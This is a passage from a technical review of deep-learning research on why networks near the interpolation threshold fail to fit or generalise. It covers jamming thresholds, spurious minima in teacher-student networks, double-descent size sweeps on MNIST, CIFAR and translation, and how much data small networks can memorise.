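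On random data, N* grew in proportion to P. Depth, input dimension and the loss function made little difference, while the optimiser, batch size and learning rate moved the threshold slightly. Shorter training moved it towards larger networks, and with many examples and few steps, no network tested fitted all the examples. Some networks that seem stuck after a short run are therefore converging slowly, as in explanation (b).

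Geiger and colleagues also tested MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the ten combinations of pixels that vary most across the images, because with all 784 pixels most of the weights would have been in the first layer. N* was much smaller than for random data and grew more slowly than *P*, though they could not tell whether it would keep growing or level off. Real images share structure, so one setting of the weights can satisfy many constraints at once.

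The theory also predicts a jump at the threshold N*. Just below N*, the loss is tiny but N_Δ must still be at least a fixed fraction of *N*, and just above N*, N_Δ is zero. Geiger and colleagues tested this with three ReLU networks of about 8,000 parameters and different depths, each trained for 10 million steps on varying amounts of random data. With up to 2.8 examples per parameter, the networks satisfied every constraint. Beyond 2.9, they left about 0.75 constraints per parameter unsatisfied, above the predicted minimum of 0.25. Few runs ended in between. Of 128 runs with three hidden layers, 37 satisfied every constraint and 74 left more than 0.4 per parameter unsatisfied. On MNIST, the number of unsatisfied constraints per parameter jumped to about 0.5.

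These numbers put N* at roughly 0.35P for random data, about one eleventh of the upper bound of 4P. The bound is correct but loose, and a network far below it can still train to zero loss. Unlike N_Δ, the number of misclassified examples rises smoothly from zero as the loss grows, because an example that just misses the margin is still classified correctly. The change therefore looks gradual if one tracks only training error.

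Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 parameters on 11,000 random examples, far more than it could fit. The Hessian had only 11 directions of downward curvature after 10 million steps and 6 after 100 million, all very slight. The network was therefore close to a true minimum with positive loss, not just training slowly. Either explanation (a) or a lack of capacity could account for this, and the Hessian at one point cannot distinguish them.

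### What the peak at N* implies

Spigler and colleagues then measured test error. They trained networks with five hidden layers, from 1 to 3,000 units wide, on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 of the reduced MNIST images. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak and then fell slowly. When they divided each network's size by the N* for its training set, the three peaks lined up at 1. They also recorded the lowest test error each network reached during training, and this curve had no such peak. This method slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, since in practice one would have to estimate the best moment to stop from held-out data.

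Test error peaks at N*, the size below which networks can no longer fit the training data. Networks larger than N* reach zero training loss, so the rise in test error as they shrink towards N* is entirely a generalisation failure, (c) or (d). Failure to fit raises test error only in networks far smaller than N*.

As in Advani and Saxe's linear model, a network of the critical size learns a decent function during training, then makes it worse by fitting the last few examples. The labels were clean, but the ten numbers describing each image presumably do not always determine whether the digit is odd, and such cases act like label noise. Later work by the same group linked the cusp to the size of the network's output function, which diverges at N*, and found that an average of several networks does best near the threshold. Similarly, the linear model's fitted weights blow up when *d* is close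 to *n*.

### Bad minima with unlimited data

The jamming argument limits where bad minima can exist but gives no example of one. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that such minima exist even in a setting where a perfect solution is guaranteed. The target is a small "teacher" network that adds up the outputs of *k* ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. A "student" network of the same form, with at least *k* units, has to reproduce it. The loss is averaged over all possible Gaussian inputs, as if the training set were infinite. The student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights.

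They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with positive loss and upward curvature in every direction. A computer then checked, in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, that the gradient was small enough and the curvature strong enough to force a true local minimum within a tiny distance. This established bad minima for students that match the teacher's size, for every *k* from 6 to 20. They also counted how often 1,000 random starts ended in one:

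| Teacher's units | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

They found no bad minima when students of up to 20 units had at least two more units than the teacher. Extra units lowered the risk of getting stuck, but size alone did not. A 20-unit student of a 20-unit teacher got stuck in 94% of runs, compared with 0.3% for a 6-unit student of a 6-unit teacher.

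The stuck networks are nearly right. In the six-unit case, five student units each settle close to a different teacher unit, but the sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit. The other five lean slightly towards that teacher unit, which helps compensate for the error. The sixth unit would have to turn round to correct it, and every small step in that direction raises the loss. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds the same pattern more generally. Final losses cluster at separate levels, and each level corresponds to a particular number of student units pointing the wrong way. With 17 teacher units and two extra student units, most runs ended with a loss near zero.

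This is a pure case of explanation (a). Training fails although a perfect network of the same size exists, and the loss here is also the test error, so there is no gap between fitting and generalising. The stuck networks still fit the teacher well, however. Their loss averages 0.025 with six units and 0.033 with twenty, while always predicting the teacher's average output would give about 1.02 and 3.4, so they miss about 2% and 1% of the variation.

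Adding units doesn't always remove bad minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that for one teacher with three units and two inputs, students of every width from three up have a bad minimum. For a student with exactly three units, the loss rises in every direction around that minimum. For wider students, the loss is flat in some directions, but no small move lowers it. This doesn't contradict the jamming bound, which places no restriction when *P* is infinite.

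### What one extra unit changes

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) explains part of the effect of spare units by counting symmetries. Its results cover networks with smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Replacing one hidden unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and dividing its outgoing weight between them in any proportion, doesn't change the function the network computes. One point in the narrow network's weight space therefore becomes a line in the wider network's. If the gradient is zero at the original point, it is zero along the line.

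A wider network contains the solutions of the narrow one, but also the points where gradient descent can get stuck. Suppose a task needs at least four hidden units and has one solution of that size, apart from reordering the units. The 4! = 24 orderings give 24 separate points with zero loss. With a fifth unit, the zero-loss solutions form 360 flat pieces that together make a single connected set.

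Şimşek and colleagues compared the numbers of such pieces and of flat families of points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. For a task that needs 30 units, their formulas show that each distinct stationary point of a 29-unit network gives rise to about 6.6 times as many of these families in a 31-unit network as there are solution pieces. In very wide networks, the solution pieces outnumber the families. Under an assumption about how many distinct stationary points the narrower networks have, the ratio of all such families to solution pieces is at most (29/30)^m at width *m*, or about 0.00004 at width 300.

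The number of families of critical points does not show how often training reaches them. Many of these points are saddles, where some directions still lower the loss, but gradient descent can slow down near a saddle for so long that it appears stuck. The experiments are at least consistent with the counts. With a four-unit teacher and 50 random starts, students with five units reached zero loss in only some runs, while students with 45 units reached it in every run.

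Another of their experiments separates explanation (a) from a lack of capacity. They trained 50 students with 10 hidden units each on data from a four-unit teacher, and all 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose outgoing weights added up to zero. Merging the copies and deleting the rest would reduce each student to a perfect four-unit network. So the small solution exists and a wide network finds it in every run, but training a network of nearly the minimum size often fails.

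### How much width, and which starting weights

Several later results give conditions under which gradient descent cannot get stuck. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends a well-known 2018 result to the GELU and SiLU units common in current models, and to a single attention layer. If a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and its starting weights densely cover the space of possible weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps can converge only to the lowest loss. A network with few units cannot meet this condition, because its few starting points cannot cover the space densely.

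*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that, outside a set of weights with zero volume, every point with zero gradient fits the training data exactly. As the paper notes, training can still converge to a point in that set, even if the set contains only one point.

In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) study networks with one hidden layer of smoothed ReLU units and fixed outgoing weights. They prove that if the loss ever falls below 1/n^(1+C), where *n* is the number of examples and *C* is a constant, gradient descent with suitable step sizes then drives it to zero, however few units the network has. A small network of this kind can therefore get stuck only before its loss reaches that level. How wide it must be to get there depends heavily on the data.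 If the data form four well-separated clusters, a single step from random weights is enough, and the width needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n*.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in practice, can greatly increase the width a network needs to avoid bad minima. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) divide the weight space of a two-layer ReLU network into regions where each unit is active on a fixed set of training examples. Earlier work had shown that, without weight decay, few regions contain bad minima once the width is around *n*/*d*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of inputs. A network of that width has about *n* weights in its hidden layer, so this is the same scaling as the jamming bound. With weight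 decay, they prove that a width of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) is enough to put a global minimum in almost every region, and that for some data a much smaller width is not enough. For 100 examples with 10 inputs, the two widths are on the order of 10 without weight decay and 10²⁰ with it.

The increase is so large because many solutions fit the data, but very few do so with the smallest possible weights. A bad minimum of the penalised loss often fits the data well but has larger weights than necessary. The theorem is therefore mostly about which fit training finds, rather than whether it finds one.

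Small starting weights can produce the same outcome at any width. For one family of datasets, Boursier and colleagues prove that training ends, with high probability, at a near-perfect fit that misses the global minimum of the penalised loss. The whole network then behaves like a single ReLU unit, which they consider partly good because the function is simple. The consequences can be worse without weight decay. In earlier work they cite, infinitely wide ReLU networks with small enough starting weights fail to fit their training data. Presumably the conditions of the dense-coverage theorem do not hold there. Width therefore does not guarantee a good solution regardless of the starting weights.

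### The set of solutions at the threshold

Physicists now describe the threshold through the set of all weights with zero training loss. Huang and Deng define the threshold by capacity. In their account, this set is thin and low-dimensional when it first appears at the threshold, and it usually widens into a high-dimensional connected region above the threshold. Where solutions are scarce, a small change in the data or labels can move all of them far, which would explain the peak in test error. This is a geometric version of explanation (d).

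The counting argument is reliable for simple models but less so for deep networks, as Huang and Deng acknowledge. Şimşek and colleagues point to a finite dataset on which other researchers found isolated solutions even in an overparameterised ReLU network. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (2026) still finds the jamming analogy useful, but concludes that no existing approach fully explains the transition or why test error keeps falling beyond it.

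A larger solution set does not necessarily contain better solutions. In the teacher-student problem of Şimşek and colleagues, with unlimited data and suitable units, every zero-loss parameter setting of a wider network computes exactly the teacher's function, so extra units only make that function easier to find. With limited data, zero-loss solutions can make different predictions on new inputs, so it matters which one training reaches.

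Networks just below the measured threshold may still have solutions that training fails to find. Geiger and colleagues suspect that the networks in their experiments were caught in local minima, because the threshold N* shifted when they changed the optimiser, and a limit set by capacity alone would not shift. The shifts were small, so training may fail only slightly before capacity runs out. Teacher-student experiments show that training can fail on networks large enough to fit the data, but these experiments use tiny networks and targets that a small network can match exactly. Nobody knows the smallest network that could fit a set of photographs, so the gap between what networks can fit and what training can achieve is unknown for such data.

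## Experiments that shrink a network and record its errors

The simplest way to study a shrinking network is to train the same kind of network at many widths on the same data and record the training and test error at each width. Researchers have run these size sweeps on handwritten digits, photographs, translation and arithmetic. In most of them, there is a range of widths where test error gets worse as the network shrinks, even though training error is still zero. Sweeps give weaker evidence about the cause, because they record only the solutions that training found.

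### Digits, and a scheme for training small networks

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, using SGD and the squared loss. Each image has 784 pixels and there are ten classes, so a network with *H* hidden units has 785*H* + 10(*H* + 1) weights, including biases. Test error peaked at the interpolation threshold, which they found at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights (examples times classes), or about 50 hidden units.

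Below the threshold, the final loss depended heavily on the random starting weights and didn't always fall as the network grew. Lack of capacity can't explain a rise in training loss with width, because a wider network can represent every solution a narrower one can. When the loss does rise, optimisation has failed, either by (a) getting stuck or (b) converging slowly.

Their remedy, weight reuse, relies on the same fact. For example, to train a network with 12 hidden units after one with 10, they start the first 10 units from the trained weights and the other two from small random numbers. The larger network starts with about the same training loss as the smaller one, and training lowers it further, so training loss falls steadily as networks grow. Above the threshold, they use random starting weights because networks there easily reach near-zero loss.

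Weight reuse makes each network at least about as good as the smaller one before it, but each may still be worse than its size allows. If the network with 10 units is stuck at a poor solution, the one with 12 starts from that solution and may stay there.

The scheme also changes how networks are trained at the size where the peak occurs. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues cut the step size by 10% every 500 epochs (passes through the data) and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly, or after 6,000 epochs. Above it, they kept the step size fixed and always ran 6,000 epochs. A network just below the threshold also starts with weights already trained in all the smaller networks, so its weights may have had far more steps in total than those of a network just above.

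To check whether weight reuse had produced the peak, the researchers repeated the MNIST sweep with random starting weights at every size. The results varied much more from run to run and training loss no longer fell steadily with width, but the peak was still clearly visible. So weight reuse mostly smoothed the curve for networks smaller than the one at the peak.

Belkin and colleagues think that poor optimisation tends to hide double descent. If small networks end at very different losses from run to run, the variation can obscure both the U-shaped curve and the rise to the peak. They add that earlier researchers may have missed double descent because the peak covers a narrow range of network sizes, which a coarse sweep can skip, and because practitioners usually stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving.

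Another sweep used a random Fourier feature model, where optimisation cannot fail because the first layer's random weights stay fixed and the last layer is calculated directly as the minimum-norm solution. On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. The length of the weight vector peaked at the same size. With many more features, the error fell below its lowest point to the left of the peak. The whole curve can therefore appear on real images without gradient descent. The peak in trained networks could still have another cause, but none is needed to explain it.

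### Photographs and translation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran much larger sweeps in 2019, with three families of networks. The first was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. The second was a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN), with four layers that slide small filters across the image. In both, successive groups of layers have *k*, 2*k*, 4*k* and 8*k* filters, and the sweep varies *k*. A standard ResNet18 has *k* = 64. The CNN has 378*k*² + 152*k* + 10 weights, or about 1.56 million at *k* = 64. The third was the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with six layers that process the input and six that generate the output.

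Within each sweep, networks of every size were trained in the same way. The image networks ran for 4,000 epochs with Adam or for 500,000 steps with SGD, which is about 1,280 epochs on 50,000 images. The Transformers ran for 80,000 steps. The runs used no weight decay or other explicit penalty, except in experiments that tested its effect. Any label noise was added once, before training began. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, but 100 classes instead of ten.

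| Data | Network and optimiser | Added label noise | Peak in the size sweep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | None | No |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10%, 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | None | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | None | No, a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 5% to 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | None, 10%, 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | None | Yes |
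| Translation, two language pairs | Transformer, Adam | None | Yes |

With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets' test error plateaus around the threshold and then falls again. Label noise turns this plateau into a peak, and more noise makes the peak more prominent. In their blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues call the peak without label noise "much smaller and easy to miss".

They don't think wrong labels are essential, however. Suppose someone changes some labels by a fixed rule that is far too complicated for the network to detect. A perfect predictor would apply the rule and make no mistakes, so in that sense the labels contain no noise. But training would go exactly as it does with random errors, and the same peak would appear. On this view, label noise stands in for anything in the data that the network can't easily express. That would explain why CIFAR-100 and translation, which are harder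 tasks, produce peaks with their original labels.

In the two CNN sweeps on clean CIFAR-10, test error peaked with Adam but not with SGD. This hints that the peak depends partly on which fit training finds. If every fit at a given width did badly on new images, SGD could do better only by not fitting the training data. The evidence is limited because the two optimisers ran for different lengths of time and may have reached their thresholds at different widths.

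Label noise, data augmentation and extra training data all move the threshold towards larger networks, because each gives the network more to fit. The peak moved with the threshold every time. This is the best evidence from these sweeps that the two are connected, since a peak caused by a peculiarity of one width would not have moved.

A larger training set lowers the test error at most network sizes, but it also shifts the curve to the right. In the Transformer sweep on German-to-English translation, the shift outweighed the general drop in error at some intermediate sizes, where models trained on 18,000 samples had a higher test loss than models trained on 4,000. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, training on four times as many images didn't help over a range of widths.

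The result shows that these Transformers weren't too small to translate better, because training on less data had produced better weights at the same sizes. But those weights presumably didn't fit all 18,000 samples, so the result doesn't show that a better fit to the larger training set was available.

### Where the replications disagree

Later researchers have repeated the MNIST experiment several times, with mixed results. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits, as Belkin and colleagues had, but used cross-entropy loss and trained for 4,000 epochs. With the original labels, training error reached about zero near 15 hidden units, and test error kept falling beyond that without a peak. Peaks appeared when they randomised 10% or 20% of the labels. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label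 Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, used nearly the same set-up and found a very small peak with the original labels, which they attribute to mistakes in MNIST.

Gu and colleagues' threshold of 15 units corresponds to about 12,000 weights, less than a third of the 40,000 in the original experiment. The difference in loss probably explains much of this gap. A network classifies an image correctly when the right class has the highest output, but the squared loss is zero only when all ten outputs match their targets. The original count includes a factor of ten because each image therefore sets ten conditions.

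Umar and colleagues also found that adding label noise lowered test error on MNIST in networks well below the threshold. They cite earlier work suggesting that small networks have rugged loss surfaces, where randomness in training helps. If that explains the result, training on clean labels missed better solutions available to networks of the same size, which would be one of the few pieces of evidence for explanation (a) in these sweeps. On CIFAR-10, noise made little difference to the test error of small networks.

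Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, saw only the second descent. They trained networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all 60,000 MNIST digits. At each training-set size, ten or fewer units were enough to reach zero training error, and from there test error fell steadily as width increased. Any first descent and peak would have to occur at the few widths below ten units.

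Their procedure may also have helped to hide a peak. They stopped each run at convergence or zero training error, whichever came first, so a narrow network stopped training as soon as it classified every training digit correctly. The result for all 60,000 digits is surprising in any case, because a network with ten units has 7,960 weights, and Gu and colleagues needed about 15 units for 4,000 digits. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and computed the gradient over the whole training set at each step, but these choices seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

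Replications on CIFAR-10 get similar results with noisy labels but different results with clean ones. Gu and colleagues, who trained for only 200 epochs without augmentation, found peaks for both CNNs and ResNet18s with no added label noise, where the original ResNet sweep had a plateau. They suggest that CIFAR-10 contains more labelling errors than MNIST, which may explain why they saw a peak only on CIFAR-10. It doesn't explain why the two groups got different results on CIFAR-10, so the training settings must matter too.

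Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained the five-layer CNN at many widths with eight random starts each, and reproduced the peak with 20% label noise. They then trained and tested the networks with every label replaced by a random one. Because random labels can't be predicted, the best a network can do is give each of the ten classes the same probability, for a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.30. At *k* = 14, near the threshold, the trained networks had an average test cross-entropy of 8.66. They had fitted the training labels almost perfectly and were confidently wrong about new images. Wider networks also fitted the random labels, but their test loss was lower than at the peak.

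In this experiment too, a network of the same size can have a lower test loss than the trained one. Setting the last layer to zero gives every class equal probability and a test loss of 2.30. But that network fits none of the training labels, so it isn't another way to fit the training data.

Double descent also appears outside images and language. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports it in networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums where only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts) when some of the training examples have wrong answers. It occurred across several activation functions, noise levels and optimisers.

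### What else gets worse near the threshold

Several groups have studied what changes besides test error in networks that fit their training data perfectly, to find out how a fit at the threshold differs from a fit far beyond it.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. They trained CNNs with *k* from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, for 4,000 epochs and without any explicit regularisation. For each network they calculated

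J = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∂ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂xᵢ‖

which is the average rate at which the loss on a training image changes as its pixels change. They also measured curvature, the rate at which this slope itself changes, along small changes of colour that keep an image realistic. Finally, they averaged both quantities over paths leading away from each image, along which they removed more and more of its fine detail.

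Training error reached zero at *k* = 15. If the CNN has the same layers as the one in the 2019 sweeps, it has about 87,000 weights at that width, far fewer than the 500,000 given by multiplying the number of examples by the number of classes. Sensitivity and curvature peaked at this threshold and fell quickly in wider networks. The peaks were higher around wrongly labelled images. The same pattern appeared in ResNet18s trained with Adam and augmentation, where the threshold was *k* = 18, and in CNNs trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

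A network that only just fits its data changes its predictions abruptly around the training images, while a wide network fits the same images smoothly. One would expect this if the narrow network has to bend its function sharply to reach every label. However, part of the fall in *J* beyond the threshold may occur only because the network assigns higher probabilities to the training labels. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the sensitivity of the outputs, so it shrinks when either one does. This affects the measurements along paths less, because the loss there is well above zero near the threshold.

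Gamba and colleagues found that their widest networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a whole neighbourhood of a mislabelled image. This contradicts a common picture of how wide networks tolerate wrong labels, which comes from fitting polynomials of very high degree. Those curves make a narrow spike at each bad point and stay close to the truth elsewhere. The widest networks still did better overall than networks at the threshold, presumably because they treated the far more numerous clean images just as smoothly.

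To test this interpretation, they concentrated the label noise in 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, changing 80% of the labels in each. Test error still showed double descent on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones, although the wide networks fitted all the classes smoothly. In another test, they trained on entirely random labels. Sensitivity still peaked at the threshold and fell in wider networks, but test error stayed near chance at every width. Past the threshold, wider networks are therefore smoother regardless of the data, but smoothness helps only if most nearby labels are right.

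In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) reports that beyond the interpolation threshold, larger models did better on new data and ended in flatter minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss less. Johannsen suggests that wide networks may have more of these flat minima available, which would partly explain the second descent.

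Gu and colleagues examined how networks represent mislabelled training images, using the outputs of the last hidden layer as the representation. For each mislabelled image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar representations and noted the majority class. They then calculated *P*, the share of mislabelled images for which this was the true class. A high *P* means that the network still places a cat labelled "dog" among the cats, and that only the last layer gives it the wrong label.

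On MNIST, *P* stayed around 70% as test error rose towards its peak, then increased to nearly 100% beyond the threshold. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, it rose to about 60%, fell before the threshold and returned to about 60% in the widest networks. In both cases *P* roughly followed test accuracy. Gu and colleagues conclude that wide networks isolate wrong labels among correct ones, so they still classify a new image correctly when it resembles a mislabelled one.

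Their ResNet18 results contradict this account, as they acknowledge. *P* fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, meaning that the networks had placed every mislabelled image among images of its wrongly assigned class. Test error still showed double descent, so the second descent does not require isolating the noise in the hidden layers, although isolating it may contribute in simpler networks.

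Umar and colleagues trained ten networks of each width on the same data from different starting weights. For each of 2,000 test images, they found the nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked where that neighbour ranked by distance in a second network's. The average rank, scaled so that 0 means the same neighbours and 1 means no relation, peaked near the width where test error peaked and fell towards zero in very wide networks. Two networks of the same width therefore represent the same images noticeably differently at the threshold, but their representations are almost interchangeable far beyond it.

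### What zero training error rules out

Among networks wide enough to reach exactly zero training error, failure to fit the training data can't explain why the narrower ones do worse. This argument may not cover every network to the right of the threshold, because Nakkiran and colleagues set the threshold using a generous tolerance of ε = 0.1. A network slightly to the right of it may still fail to fit many of the mislabelled images.

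Networks with zero training error can still differ in training loss, because a narrow network can classify every image correctly with less certainty than a wide one. The sweep by Cheng and Spiegel makes this less of a concern, because training cross-entropy came close to zero at the threshold and stayed there for all larger widths, while test cross-entropy fell substantially. In the MNIST sweeps of Spigler and colleagues, networks above the threshold reached a training loss of exactly zero, yet their test error still rose as they shrank towards the peak.

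Test error doesn't always peak at the width where training error first reaches zero. In the ResNet18s that Gamba and colleagues trained with augmentation, it peaked at a slightly smaller width. They think the mismatch comes from the coarse steps between the widths they tested. Even if the mismatch is real, failure to fit the training data doesn't explain it, because between the bottom of the U and the peak, networks that fit less of the data have lower test error.

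That leaves explanation (c), that training reaches a poor fit although a good one exists, and explanation (d), that no good fit exists at that size. A size sweep alone can't distinguish them, since it yields one trained network per width and random start. It also can't locate Huang and Deng's capacity threshold, because it shows only where a particular training procedure stopped fitting.

The success of a wide network also doesn't show what a narrow one could do, because a good fit found with 64 filters may need all 64.

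*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions (2026)* describes a clear case of (c), though in very wide networks. In a sweep of networks with one hidden layer on a subset of MNIST, the second descent ran from about 50 to 1,000 hidden units, and then test error rose again. Networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units reached zero training error but had very large test errors. Retraining a network with 5,000 units for 4,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 brought the test error down, so good fits existed at that width and the original training had missed them.

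The evidence at the threshold itself is more indirect. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that effectively only one function fits the training data there, and that it is a bad one. If so, networks that start from different weights and fit the data should compute roughly the same function. Umar and colleagues found that their networks disagreed most near the peak, which suggests that several fits exist. This doesn't rule out a single function, because two networks can represent images differently in their hidden layers and still give the same answers, and because networks at the peak may not all have fitted every label. Even if there are several fits, all of them may be bad. Showing that a good one exists at the critical size would require finding it, probably with a method other than the one used in the sweep.

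## How much data small networks can be trained to fit

Size sweeps don't show how much data a network of a given size could fit. One way to find out is to derive the weights mathematically instead of training the network. Networks built this way fit data with very few weights, while trained networks of the same size usually fit much less.

### Weights that a proof can construct

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network can fit any *n* labelled points, if no two are too close together, using a number of weights that grows like √n (ignoring logarithmic factors). The network is 12 units wide and very deep. No construction can do much better, because a ReLU network with *W* weights can produce every possible labelling of at most about *W*² points.

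The first layers project all the inputs onto a line and spread them out so that neighbours are at least 2 apart. The proof then divides the points, in order along the line, into about √(n log n) groups. For each group, it encodes the points' positions in the binary digits of one huge whole number and their labels in the digits of another, and uses both numbers as weights. Given an input, the network retrieves the two numbers for its group and decodes the positions one by one. When a position matches the input's, the network outputs the corresponding label.

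With 10,000 points, there are about 365 groups of 27. The number that holds one group's positions is over 800 bits long, whereas training normally uses 32 bits per weight.

Every construction needs this precision. A network with a fixed architecture and *W* weights of *B* binary digits each can compute at most 2^(WB) different functions, and *n* points in two classes have 2ⁿ possible labellings. A network that can fit all of them therefore needs WB ≥ n. With 32-digit weights, it can fit arbitrary labels for at most 32 points per weight, whatever its architecture. Vardi and colleagues prove a similar bound and show that their construction comes close to it at every level of precision.

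Such a proof doesn't show what gradient descent can do. It constructs the weights by sorting the data and packing digits together, without using the slope of a loss. The labels depend on the last few of several hundred digits, so any ordinary training step would disrupt a whole group of labels at once. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether SGD can fit *n* points with far fewer than *n* weights. Earlier, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that SGD quickly lowers the loss further if it starts near weights that already fit the data. But this assumes that some other method has found that starting point.

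The constructed network is also useless for prediction, because it is a lookup table that gives a sensible answer to a new input only by luck. If weights could have unlimited precision, deep networks would pass Huang and Deng's capacity threshold, the size at which some fit first exists, with very few weights. Explanation (d) would be mostly unaffected, since it also covers the case where fits exist but all of them do badly on new data.

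### How much trained networks fit

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the EMC, the largest training set that a procedure can fit, for many kinds of network. They trained each network on a small random sample, then repeatedly retrained it from fresh weights on larger samples until it no longer classified every example correctly. They retried each failure from three more random starts. Accepting 98% training accuracy instead of 100% changed the results little.

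A network that runs out of time looks the same as one that lacks capacity. To rule this out, they required every run to pass three checks:

- The gradient over the whole training set is smaller than a threshold, which they set by hand for each type of network.
- The average loss has not fallen for ten epochs in a row.
- The Hessian of the loss has no eigenvalue below −0.01, so no direction curves downward more than slightly.

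They tested MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and three tabular datasets, including records of people's incomes. These sets are too small to test the limits of large networks, so they also generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. The networks included CNNs, vision transformers (Transformers that process images) and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose layers are fully connected. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each set-up and used no weight decay or data augmentation.

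Most of these networks could fit far fewer examples than they had weights. However, CNNs, unlike MLPs, fitted more of the synthetic images than they had weights when the images had their real labels. The tabular data were the easiest to fit. Among the image datasets, MNIST was the easiest and ImageNet the hardest.

Both types fitted far fewer images when the labels were random. A network that has learned to recognise cats can fit many more cat images without extra weights, so with real labels the EMC measures learning as well as storage. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise them. The number of randomly labelled images a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights, as in linear regression, but the networks needed more weights per example.

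When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained CNNs with 8-bit weights, the networks fitted about one randomly labelled image for every four weights, or 32 bits. A label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so these networks stored roughly a tenth of what the counting argument allows. How many images a network can fit also depends on more than its number of adjustable weights. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues restricted training to a random low-dimensional slice of a CNN's weight space, the network fitted more images per adjustable parameter, with both real and random labels.

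Networks that fitted many more real labels than random ones also generalised better. The percentage difference between how many real and random labels a network could fit had a correlation of −0.93 with the gap between training and test performance for CNNs, and −0.87 for MLPs.

### SGD fits more than full-batch gradient descent

On CIFAR-100 with real labels, CNNs fitted more images when trained with SGD than with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the examples at every step. SGD did about as well as Shampoo, an optimiser that adjusts each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature.

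Because the networks are the same, this comparison can rule out lack of capacity. If SGD fits a training set that full-batch gradient descent fails to fit, weights that fit the set must exist at that size, so the failure must be one of optimisation. If the three checks worked as intended, the cause is explanation (a), in which training gets stuck at a needlessly high loss.

But SGD's advantage disappeared with random labels, so it probably comes from SGD's tendency to find rules that also hold for new images, rather than from being better at lowering the loss in general. If so, the next images added to the training set are already nearly fitted. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest a similar link to generalisation. The result agrees with the jamming experiments of Geiger and colleagues, where changing the optimiser moved the threshold on random data only slightly.

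### What the Hessian check cannot prove

The Hessian check is meant to distinguish a minimum from a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction, but it can miss a shallow saddle. For example, an eigenvalue of −0.009 passes the check. At a learning rate of 0.01, a small displacement in that direction grows by 0.009% per step and takes about 7,700 steps to double, while ten epochs over 50,000 images in batches of 128 is only about 3,900 steps. The loss could therefore look flat for all ten epochs while the network slowly left the saddle. In these runs the learning rate also shrank during training, which would slow the escape further.

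The kinks in a ReLU network's loss add another difficulty, because the Hessian describes the loss on only one side of a kink and may not reveal a direction on the other side that lowers the loss.

Even a perfect check would show only that no nearby weights have a lower loss. If a failed run passes the check, slow convergence, explanation (b), is unlikely, but the cause may be either explanation (a) or a lack of capacity, as with the tanh network of Geiger and colleagues. Only a comparison between two optimisers, like the one above, can distinguish these two causes, and only for training sets that one of the optimisers managed to fit.

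### Wide networks that stop before fitting the data

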